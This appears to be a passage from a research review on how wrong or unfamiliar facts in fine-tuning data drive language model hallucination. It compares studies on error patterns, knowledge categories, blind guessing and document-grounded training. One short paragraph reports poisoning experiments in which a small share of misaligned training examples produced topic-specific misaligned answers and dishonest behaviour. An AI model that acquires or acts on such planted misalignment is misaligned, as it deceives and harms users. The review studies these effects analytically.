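Errors in training data can be systematic or incidental. Suppose a teacher uses the misprinted guidebook to answer 40 different questions about the Port Ellery lighthouse and gives the date as 1891 each time. The student can learn that date as easily as a true one. If the teacher had guessed a different year each time, no single wrong year would have had much support in the data.

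Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was

$$s = \frac{c}{c + w}$$

where c is the probability that the model gives to the correct solution, and w is the total probability it gives to all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. With random errors, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, so it favoured correct solutions. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, no model showed this preference, and the scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. The contrast has exceptions, since with one differently constructed false rule the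 models did favour the correct solutions slightly.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, found that confident errors became more common when the training data contained more wrong answers, and also when those answers were more consistent. They count an error as confident if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in its correct answers.

Before training, the student model may or may not be able to give the true answer. LLaMA 2 could often identify the true answers to Cho's questions about everyday objects and school science, so it could learn to avoid them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also chose facts that their model could already give correctly. They did not test events after the model's training data ends, for which it would have no true answer to contradict. A hallucinated answer about an obscure fact is more like this untested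 case than like a claim that humans live on the Sun.

Errors may also be confined to one topic or spread across many. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions but gave some to questions about the sea. For example, 8.7% of its answers to a message about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Measuring only the overall error rate can therefore miss a problem. If 10% of all training answers are wrong and most of the errors concern drug doses, a student model could learn to give bad answers about doses while its average scores hardly change.

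Very small amounts of bad training data may be enough to affect some behaviours. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that 1% misaligned examples in a training mix was enough to cause dishonest behaviour, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports the same for 1–5%. Both results concern deliberately misaligned examples, so they do not show that 1% of ordinary factual mistakes would have the same effect.

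### How far this reconciles Cho with FANNO

The contrast between Cho's results and *FANNO* looks less sharp once these differences are clear.

| Experiment | Wrong training answers | Pattern of errors | Did the student know better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho | 0–100% | A random wrong option with a matching explanation | Often |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 10–90% | Deliberately bad answers in one subject | Probably often, but not measured |
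| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | All, at several levels of wrongness | Deliberate errors, mild to absurd | Yes, to a degree they measured |
| *FANNO* | Unknown | The teacher's own mistakes | Unknown |

The likely number of extra errors in *FANNO* explains much of its result. Suppose its answers from memory had an error rate 10 percentage points higher than its answers from documents, and that each error did as much damage as one of Cho's. Linear interpolation between Cho's LLaMA 2 results at 0% and 25% then predicts a loss of 1.9 points on ARC, 1.2 on MMLU and less than 0.1 on HellaSwag. With only one training run per style, *FANNO* could easily have missed losses of this size.

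The real effect was probably smaller. Cho's false answers were wrong in both their main claim and their explanation, whereas long advice can contain one invented detail and still be mostly sound. Cho also trained on about 20,000 records for five passes, compared with about 1,000 in *FANNO*.

The errors in *FANNO* also probably followed no simple rule. A student trained only on false answers can lower its loss by avoiding the right answer, but that strategy would fail when most of the answers are correct, or when the student does not know the right one. LLaMA-2-7B was weaker than the teacher, so it may often have been unable to recognise the teacher's mistakes.

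This reconciliation supports only a modest version of *FANNO*'s conclusion. A small or moderate number of scattered errors may leave multiple-choice scores almost unchanged, but the truth of the answers clearly matters when errors are frequent or follow a pattern. No experiment has varied the amount, pattern and familiarity of the errors separately while keeping the wording of the answers the same. Neither Cho nor the *FANNO* team checked the facts in students' long answers. If false answers about obscure facts harm a student, the cause must be something other than learning to avoid true answers it could already give.

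## The view that what matters is whether the model already knew the answer

Training a model on a false answer about an obscure fact may do harm because the model does not know the fact, not because the answer is false. If so, a true answer to the same question could do just as much harm, and fact-checking the data would not remove the problem. John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg argued this in 2023. Later experiments show that training on unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate, but few compare true unfamiliar answers with false familiar ones.

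### The argument

According to The Decoder's report of his talk, Schulman starts from the idea that a pretrained model contains a kind of knowledge graph, a store of linked facts, and that fine-tuning teaches the model a function that works on this graph and produces text. If the graph already links Star Wars to science fiction, a training record that asks for the film's genre gives the model practice in finding and stating that link, without adding a new fact. In Schulman's Han Solo example, the link is missing, so the model practises answering without one.

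Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, excluding creative requests and tasks based on a supplied text. If the model already knows the answer, training strengthens the link from the question to the stored answer, and the model should get better at similar questions. If it doesn't know the answer, it can only memorise the training example or generalise the habit of answering without knowledge, and developers want models to generalise.

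Unfamiliar records favour guessing, even if every answer in the data is true, because guessing has a lower training loss on them than declining. Suppose a student could learn either to guess plausibly or to decline when it cannot answer a question. On questions it can answer, both rules produce the same text and have the same loss. On the others, guessing gives the training answer at least a little probability, while declining gives it almost none. Removing the unfamiliar records does not by itself teach a student to decline, because the familiar ones favour neither rule.

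The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* applies the original argument to Alpaca and suggests that data written by a much larger model may contain thousands of answers that the student model does not know. Conversely, a student that copies its teacher's "I don't know" on questions it could have answered may learn to refuse needlessly.

Goldberg concluded that developers need reinforcement learning, which scores answers the student writes itself, so that made-up answers become less common over time. He wrote that the argument "provably holds", but this is too strong. The argument shows that the loss rewards answering without knowledge, but experiments are needed to determine whether a student memorises the unfamiliar records or generalises from them.

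### Sorting facts by what a model can already answer

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on factual questions built from the Wikidata database. They used the reference answer to every training question, so the experiment varied how familiar the answers were to the model without adding false ones.

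To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different prompts, each beginning with four solved examples of the same type of question. For every prompt they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), sorts facts into four categories.

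| Category | Rule | Example question and reference answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17% |
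| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 36% |

On the question about Toledo District, for instance, the greedy answer was sometimes Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan.

The categories describe what the model can produce, which may be less than it has stored, but they predicted its later behaviour well. After fine-tuning on other questions, the model correctly answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions. The Unknown category was less reliable with fewer than ten prompts, because the model could answer more of the questions placed in it.

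### What happened when the model learned unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts and grouped the other three categories as Known. They tested the model on separate questions, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. Some runs stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, after five to ten passes through the data. Others continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every training answer.

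The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones. When accuracy peaked, the model could give the training answers to most of the Known questions but only a few of the Unknown ones. After that, test accuracy fell as the model learned more of the Unknown facts. With a training set that was half Unknown, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

A larger share of Unknown facts also means fewer Known ones, which could lower accuracy even if the Unknown facts do no harm. To test this, the researchers removed the Unknown records and trained on the rest. With early stopping, accuracy was almost unchanged, so the Unknown records had neither helped nor hurt. After 50 passes, the model trained without them was clearly more accurate, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts in the original data.

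The researchers summarised the effect with a linear formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{kn}}\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} + \beta_{\text{unk}}\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown training facts that the model has learned so far, and |D| is the size of the training set. The fitted values were 36.9 for β_0, 7.3 for β_kn and −8.3 for β_unk. Learning all the Unknown facts in a training set that is half Unknown therefore lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, in line with the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%. The formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy across the runs.

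The model also got worse at types of question that were not in the training data, for which β_unk was −3.0. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming the founder of an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman and Goldberg had predicted.

Gekhman and colleagues' results only partly fit Schulman and Goldberg's warning that a student would guess when it had no fact to state. The model also got questions wrong that it used to get right. When they trained it for 50 passes on Unknown facts alone, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% at the early stopping point. A habit of guessing does not obviously explain why a model would stop giving an answer it could reliably produce, and later work points instead to interference between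 new and stored facts.

The experiment used only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which Gekhman co-wrote, reproduced the loss on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Scores on known facts dropped by about 15 points in the main runs, but did not drop when the training data left out unknown facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites similar findings for long answers and for individual claims in instruction data.

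Early stopping is an easy remedy when a model has one task, because developers can watch accuracy and stop training at the peak. Gekhman and colleagues point out that it may work less well for ordinary instruction tuning, where a model learns many tasks and accuracy peaks at different times for different tasks.

### Why the best-known facts are not the best training data

If unfamiliar facts do harm, the facts a model knows best might be the safest to train on. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by training on one category at a time, with the same number of records in each set. The natural mixture in the last row has the four categories in their original proportions.

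| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes | MaybeKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall accuracy, which barely fell over 50 passes. Accuracy fell just as little with HighlyKnown facts, but the model trained on them scored about ten points lower on MaybeKnown questions. This is probably because training on facts the model always gets right does not teach it to recall the ones it gets right only sometimes.

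This result is also evidence against the view that instruction tuning teaches only form. The training sets had the same question format and short answer style, but the choice of facts changed how much of its knowledge the model could use. Gekhman and colleagues agree that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, but conclude that tuning teaches more than form.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in five LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sorted questions about locations into five levels of mastery, based on how often the base model completed the fact correctly. To measure this, they used 21 templates for each topic and sampled each prompt ten times. The lowest level had no correct completions, and the other four covered equal ranges up to 100%. They then trained each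 model for one pass on data from a single level.

Accuracy peaked at only 240 training examples at every level of mastery, and tended to fall as the researchers added more. When the training facts were ones LLaMA-3-8B had never completed correctly, it scored 8.9 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. The abstract reports a larger drop, "up to 14%", but this seems to compare 1,920 examples from the lowest mastery level with 240 from the middle one, so the facts differed in familiarity as well as number.

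At 1,920 examples, the choice of facts changed accuracy by 12 points. The table shows LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy, averaged equally over test questions from all five levels.

| Base model's success on the training facts | Topics in the training data | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.5 | 46.2 |
| Above 0%, up to 25% | 52.7 | 50.8 |
| Above 25%, up to 50% | 57.5 | 53.7 |
| Above 50%, up to 75% | 55.2 | 51.0 |
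| Above 75% | 53.9 | 50.3 |

Training again worked best on facts that the model sometimes got right. Ye and colleagues also found harm after a single pass through the data, so a short training run is not guaranteed to avoid it.

The figure of 240 can't be applied to instruction tuning in general, because the training data was all short questions about places. A model needs only a few of those to learn the format, while an assistant has to learn many more kinds of task. The larger sets also involved more training. With eight examples per update, 240 examples make 30 updates and 1,920 make 240. Some of the decline could come from the extra updates instead of the extra facts.

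### The blind-guess hypothesis

Kang and colleagues looked at what a tuned model does when a question is beyond its knowledge. They suggest that it falls back on the kinds of answer it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. A student that cannot connect these questions to their answers can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". For instruction tuning, their definition comes to

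$$G = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(q,\,a)\,\in\,U} -\log P(a)$$

U is the set of unfamiliar training records, each with a question q and a training answer a. The guess G is the single distribution P over answers that gives the lowest total loss on these records. The guess is blind because P does not depend on the question.

The total is lowest when P matches the frequencies of the answers. Suppose half the unfamiliar questions have the answer B and the other half have C. The loss per question is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the student gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it spreads the probability equally over A, B, C and D. The student can therefore halve its loss on these questions without learning any facts.

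Kang and colleagues tested this case with Llama-2-7B and MMLU. They counted a question as unfamiliar if, before tuning, the model gave the right letter a probability below about 70% (a negative log-probability above 0.36). They used two training sets, each with half familiar and half unfamiliar questions. In the first, the answers to both halves were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the familiar half was the same, but the answers to the unfamiliar questions were only B or C, in equal numbers.

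On familiar test questions, both students gave the right letter the highest probability. As the questions became less familiar, the student trained on evenly spread answers moved towards 25% for each letter. The other student moved towards 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

The second training set also rules out a simpler explanation, that an uncertain student copies the overall mix of training answers. B and C each made up 37.5% of the answers in that set, and A and D 12.5% each. A student that copied this mix would have moved towards those figures, but the student moved towards an even split between B and C. The unfamiliar records therefore influenced its guesses more than the other records did.

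The 70% cut-off is loose, since it counts many questions that the model would usually get right as unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain what happens when a question is only partly familiar. But they found the same pattern with trivia questions, where student models could learn to fall back on "I don't know", and confirmed the trivia result with Mistral-7B.

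The hypothesis concerns questions the student cannot answer, on which it can guess blindly after learning only which answers are common. Gekhman and colleagues measured a different effect, in which memorising individual unknown facts made the student worse at questions it could answer before. Early stopping may prevent that loss but still leave the student guessing.

When answers are longer, the student can pick up a level of detail rather than an answer letter. Kang and colleagues describe a student trained on detailed biographies of obscure people that, when asked about Edith Wilson, wrongly wrote that she was Lyndon Johnson's wife and had been a seamstress in Philadelphia. A student trained on biographies that left out the unfamiliar details correctly wrote only that she was a former first lady.

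### True but unfamiliar answers against familiar errors

If a blind guess depends only on the mix of unfamiliar answers, it hardly matters whether those answers are true, as with the two dates for the Port Ellery lighthouse. By contrast, a student trained on a biography of Abraham Lincoln with one wrong date may learn that date, but it can produce nearly everything else in the answer from memory, so most of the record is practice in stating what it knows. A true but unfamiliar answer could therefore do more harm than a familiar one with a small error.

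Several of the experiments above only suggest that this view is right. Gekhman and colleagues and Ye and colleagues show that true answers can do harm, but neither group compared them with false answers. The biographies in *FLAME* are also indirect evidence. Lin and colleagues' two student models stated about the same number of correct facts per biography (13.5 and 13.4), but the one trained on the more accurate biographies, written with retrieved documents, made more errors (23.7 against 21.8).

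The difference was much larger in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The model made 34.9 errors per biography when it was trained to prefer the document-based biographies to its own, and 20.7 when both the preferred and the rejected biographies were its own, ranked by accuracy. Lin and colleagues did not measure which facts the model knew, so something other than unfamiliarity could explain the harm from the document-based biographies.

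Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, collected multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law that a base model answered wrongly. They trained one copy of the model on the correct answers, which contradicted the model's own, and another on the model's wrong answers to the same questions. Both training sets included explanations and the same amount of general instruction data.

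Models usually scored higher after training on wrong but familiar answers than after training on correct ones. Ren and colleagues tested four base models on three sets of questions in each of four subjects, which makes 48 comparisons. Training on the wrong answers gave the higher score in 45 of them, and the average advantage over all 48 was 7.3 points. For example, LLaMA-2-13B scored 43.6% on history questions after training on its own errors and 32.4% after training on the correct answers. The advantage nearly disappeared for LLaMA-2-7B in engineering and law, where two of the three exceptions occurred.

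This is strong evidence that a correct answer can be worse for a student than an incorrect one, but unfamiliarity may not be the only cause. Every correct answer in the data differed from the option the base model would have chosen. A student could therefore lower its loss by learning to avoid its first choice, much as Cho's models learned to avoid the right option. That habit would hurt it on test questions where its first choice was right. The habit would not help in ordinary data, which mixes questions the student can and cannot answer.

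*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) comes closer to everyday use, because its students wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers split texts into single claims, chose which to keep, and had another model join them into training answers with the same number of claims. Some answers used claims from Wikipedia. Others used claims the student had written, selected at random, by checking them against Wikipedia, or with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the student's internal activity whether a claim is true. The table gives the percentage of claims in the students' new answers that Wikipedia supported, averaged over three models of about seven billion parameters.

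| Source of the training claims | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.9 | 29.9 | 37.1 |
| Wikipedia | 41.3 | 27.2 | 49.9 |
| Student's own, chosen at random | 46.3 | 45.7 | 43.4 |
| Student's own, supported by Wikipedia | 62.6 | 59.2 | 57.8 |
| Student's own, chosen by the probe | 68.2 | 60.8 | 64.9 |

The random selection is the fairest test of familiar errors because it kept claims whether or not they were true. Over 70% of the claims in the untuned models' biographies had no support in Wikipedia, so the training answers must have contained many errors. Models trained on these answers were still more accurate than models trained on Wikipedia's claims in six of the nine combinations of model and subject. Training on Wikipedia's claims worked better for two of the three models on medical terms, and slightly better for one on biographies.

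The probe results add to this evidence. The probe accepted more unsupported claims than the check against Wikipedia did, yet the students trained on its selection were more accurate in all nine cases. However, the claims that only the probe accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed, and a student that learns to make vaguer claims will make fewer mistakes whether or not the claims in its training data were familiar.

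Different refusal rates also complicate the comparison, because declining the hardest requests can raise the accuracy of the remaining answers. After training on plot summaries, Mistral-7B declined 66.5% of requests when its training claims were its own and chosen at random, and 29.5% when they came from Wikipedia. The researchers also inferred that the Wikipedia claims were less familiar to the model but did not measure this for each claim. They did find, however, that the probe generally helped most with subjects that are rare in a large collection of web text.

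Neither direct test added small errors to answers that the student otherwise knew. Ren and colleagues used entirely wrong answers, and the random selection contained errors of every size. Since familiar answers did well in both tests despite large errors, smaller ones would probably do even less harm, at least when they are scattered and do not repeat the same false claim.

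## Training answers written from documents

In several of the experiments so far, including *FANNO* by Zhu and colleagues, answers written from documents made poor training data. But those student models were trained to reproduce a source that was not in their input. Documents may be more useful when the student's input includes them, as it must in any product that searches for sources before answering.

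### The case for using documents

A document makes a training answer easier to check. To judge an answer from memory, a checker has to establish what is true of the world. To judge an answer written from a document, it only has to compare two texts. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, define the comparison exactly. A reply u is faithful to a set of source statements K if

$$\exists\, \Gamma \subseteq K,\ \Gamma \neq \emptyset : \ \Gamma \vDash u$$

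A source supports a reply when some of the source's statements together guarantee that the reply is true. People can apply this kind of test consistently, at least to short sources. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), two linguists labelled 200 replies by whether a source supported them. Their agreement was 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though the sources averaged only 27 words.

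The other argument is that a model expected to answer from search results or a company's files should train on that task. This includes finding the relevant passage, leaving out claims the passage does not support, and noticing when the answer is missing. Answers written from a teacher's memory give the student no practice at these skills.

### Keeping or removing the document

Whether a student gets this practice depends on what its training prompt contains. For a question q, a document d and an answer a, the total loss on the answer's tokens is one of these:

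$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{kept}} = -\log p_\theta(a \mid q, d), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{removed}} = -\log p_\theta(a \mid q)$$

Suppose a student model is trained to answer that the Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1874, and its earlier training included nothing about the town. If the prompt contains the parish history, the student might give the year a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.11. Training can lower that loss further by making the student better at finding dates in a text, a skill that applies to any document. Without the history, the student might give the year a probability of 0.01, for a loss of about 4.6, and training can lower that only by making it memorise the date or guess more readily. Removing the document should therefore do the most harm when the student hasn't already learned the facts.

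Zhu and colleagues trained the student without the source document. The 2025 version of *FANNO* recommends answers from memory partly because instruction tuning provides no documents. The 2024 version does not describe the student's prompt for the comparison of four answer styles, but the teacher had to write questions that made sense without the document. The lower scores for document-based answers therefore apply to training a student to answer from memory. The experiment did not test whether such answers teach a student to use a document supplied in the prompt.

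Removing the document can also turn a good refusal into a bad training example. A teacher model that must stick to a web page may reply that the page does not cover the request. Training on that reply with the page in the prompt teaches the student model to detect missing information, but training on it without the page teaches the student to decline for no apparent reason.

### Unsupported replies in dialogue data

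Keeping the document helps only if the training answers use it, and in some widely used datasets most answers did not. Dziri and colleagues examined three collections of human conversations in which a speaker can see a relevant text. They then fine-tuned three conversational models on each collection, giving the models the text and the conversation so far. The table shows the percentage of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported by the text.

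| Source of the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA (processes the text and the conversation separately) | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL (GPT-2 with signals that steer it towards the text) | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Dziri and colleagues counted any statement that the text did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. Much of the unsupported content written by people was therefore not factually wrong, and over half of the hallucinations in each collection expressed opinions, feelings or personal experience. In one conversation, someone who is afraid of sharks asks "Do you surf?" The other speaker has a text that defines surfing, but replies that they love to surf. Such a reply is natural between people, but a chatbot trained on replies like it learns to claim experiences it has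 never had.

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, exceeded the human rate by 15 to 19 points. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.0% of its replies were entirely unsupported, compared with 19.7% of the human replies. People often combined a fact from the text with a remark of their own, but GPT-2 mostly left out the fact. Dziri and colleagues suggest that hallucination is easier to learn than faithful use of a source, which is plausible because making a personal remark doesn't require reading the source.

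The size of the increase is uncertain. Crowd workers who labelled 4,000 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia put the hallucination rate at 74.4%, which would reduce GPT-2's increase there from 19 points to 7. The linguists' figures give the fairer comparison because the same two linguists judged both the human and the model replies. But each figure is based on only 200 replies, so DoHA's smaller increase on Wizard of Wikipedia could be due to chance.

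CTRL hallucinated much less than people did on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42% of its replies were faithful yet uncooperative, usually because they copied large parts of the text without responding to the other speaker.

### What corrected replies achieved

Correcting the data worked better. For *FaithDial*, Dziri and colleagues had crowd workers revise 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers rewrote 84.7% of the replies and edited the other speaker's next message when it no longer made sense. In the surfing conversation, the new reply explains that a bot cannot surf and gives a fact about surfers. In a sample of 500 revised replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of the originals.

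The researchers then trained one version of T5, an early Google model, on the original data and another on the corrected data. People judged 200 replies from each version for faithfulness and scored the faithful ones from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness and engagement.

| Training | Hallucinated replies | Cooperativeness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| Original data, with CTRL's signals | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
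| Corrected data | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| Original data, then corrected data | 20.9% | 3.59 | 2.37 |

This comes close to comparing corrected and uncorrected versions of the same answers, which *FANNO* did not do. Correction clearly helped, even though the corrected set was only a third as large. Better faithfulness may not explain the whole gain, because the workers also improved vague and unhelpful replies. The student first trained on the original data did at least as well as the one trained only on corrected replies, so this test detected no lasting damage from the flawed data.

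About 5.6% of the corrected replies were unfaithful, but the student model trained on them hallucinated in 23.2% of its own. An automatic classifier flagged only 4.3% of the student's replies. However, the classifier was trained on the original and edited replies, so it may have partly recognised the editors' style.

Training on *FaithDial* also reduced hallucination on other texts. On TopicalChat, the T5 model trained on *FaithDial* hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies, compared with 71.4% for one trained on TopicalChat itself. However, people found the first model's faithful replies less cooperative.

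Image-and-text data can have the same fault, with a picture in place of the document. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the training conversations for LLaVA, an image-reading model from 2023, using captions and the positions of labelled objects but not the pictures themselves. Suppose a caption mentions a table laid for dinner, and GPT-4 adds a fork that the picture does not show. LLaVA is then trained to mention the fork when given the picture, and it can lower its loss by learning that laid tables usually have forks. Such records reward the model for describing what usually appears in a scene, even when the picture does not show it.

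### FLAME and the missing document

*FLAME* is the closest independent test of training a student on document-based answers without giving it the documents. In the biography experiment, Lin and colleagues trained their students on requests paired with biographies of 500 people, without the retrieved text, and tested them on requests about 183 people. The table gives the full results, scored by the percentage of correct claims.

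| Version of Llama-2-7B | Score | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untuned, with retrieved text | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Tuned on biographies from retrieved text | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training on its own biographies, ranked by accuracy | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference training that favours retrieved text over memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

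The gap between the two students was 2.2 points after tuning and 18 points after preference training. In both cases, the less accurate student had learned to write like a model with a search tool but had no search tool itself. Lin and colleagues did not train a student with the retrieved text left in the prompt, so the pilot cannot show how much of the loss was due to removing that text.

Their remedy is to train the student on its own answers when a request calls for facts. They tried this on a larger student, Llama-2-70B, using 3,200 requests with human answers from the public Open Assistant dataset. A tuned version of the model first separated requests that need facts, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For each factual request, the untuned model wrote ten answers from memory, with five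 similar requests and their human answers as examples. The other requests kept their human answers.

In the preference training that followed, the student wrote several answers to each request. For factual requests, a checker split the answers into claims and compared each claim with retrieved text. The answers with the largest and smallest shares of supported claims then formed a pair, with the first preferred and the second rejected. Other pairs rewarded following the instruction. Documents therefore helped decide which answers to reinforce but supplied none of their content.

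Lin and colleagues tested the result on biographies, 241 factual requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-heavy requests.

| Training of Llama-2-70B | Biographies: score | Correct claims | Wrong claims | AlpacaEval facts: score | FAVA: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | – | – |
| Human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| Own answers for factual requests | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
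| Human answers, then ordinary preference training | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Own answers, then both kinds of preference pair | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

Switching to the student model's own answers removed 7.3 wrong claims per biography and only 1.2 correct ones. It recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost by tuning on human answers, but made no difference on FAVA. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new model's replies to those of the model tuned on human answers in 51.2% of comparisons, so the two models followed instructions about equally well.

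After preference training, the full method produced more correct claims and fewer wrong ones than the standard recipe on all three tests. Some of the improvement comes from saying less about obscure subjects. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the *FLAME* model wrote a shorter one.

Sorting the requests also mattered. When Lin and colleagues instead mixed human answers and the model's own answers for every request, the tuned student's biography score fell from 49.5 to 48.4 and its win rate to 47.6%. These experiments replaced human answers, not document-based ones, so they are stronger evidence for the remedy than for any explanation of the pilot's results.

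### Accepting false documents

A student model that learns to rely on documents may also rely on false ones. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) compared four open models with their untuned versions. They used multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 can easily answer and added a persuasive paragraph in favour of a wrong option. For example, the right answer to a question about the first US state is Delaware, but the added paragraph presents Virginia as the answer because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607.

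The researchers measured how often the paragraph changed a model's answer to the false option, counting only questions that the model answered correctly without the paragraph. The paragraph appeared either as a user message or as an earlier assistant message. The table shows averages over three sets of questions.

| Model | User's paragraph, untuned | User's paragraph, tuned | Assistant's paragraph, untuned | Assistant's paragraph, tuned |
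|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.1% | 70.6% | 63.2% | 46.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 80.9% | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.5% | 70.7% | 65.7% | 73.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.9% | 77.1% | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Han and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's reliance from the assistant's messages to the user's. This fits Llama-3-8B well, but the other three models became more likely to accept false paragraphs from either the user or the assistant, with a larger increase for the user's.

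Not all of this is clearly a fault. The prompt told the models to answer based on the document, so a model that chose Virginia was following its instructions, and its answer matched the document even though it was false. The developers of the released models also do not fully disclose how they trained them, so the results show a risk of tuning in general but not how much document-based answers contributed to it.

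### Instruction following against faithfulness

Training a model on ordinary instruction data can also make it less faithful to documents in the prompt. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from such documents, and then trained it on ordinary instruction data. After the second stage, its instruction-following score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness score for summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness also fell substantially among answers no longer than the reference answers, so greater length does not explain the whole loss.

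Wu and colleagues' design may have made the conflict worse. They removed tasks with documents from the instruction data to keep the two kinds of training separate, so the student model answered without sources throughout the second stage. The Hallucinations Leaderboard found that tuning usually raised faithfulness, but it compared tuned models with base models, which had no special training on documents to lose.

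Wu and colleagues also tried the opposite order, starting with Vicuna-7B, which already followed instructions.

| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, full-sentence answers and summaries | Faithfulness, short extracts | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Document tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Document tasks and instructions mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
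| Mixed, then 2,000 selected answers of its own | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The score of 0.10 probably exaggerates the original model's unfaithfulness. For short extracts, an answer counts only if it appears word for word in the document, so a correct answer would fail if the model put it in a full sentence of its own.

Mixing the two kinds of data removed most of the conflict. The last row adds a method called RESET, in which the mixed-data model writes several answers to each prompt under different sampling settings. Automatic judges then score them by

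$$\text{score} = s_{\text{task}} + 2s$$

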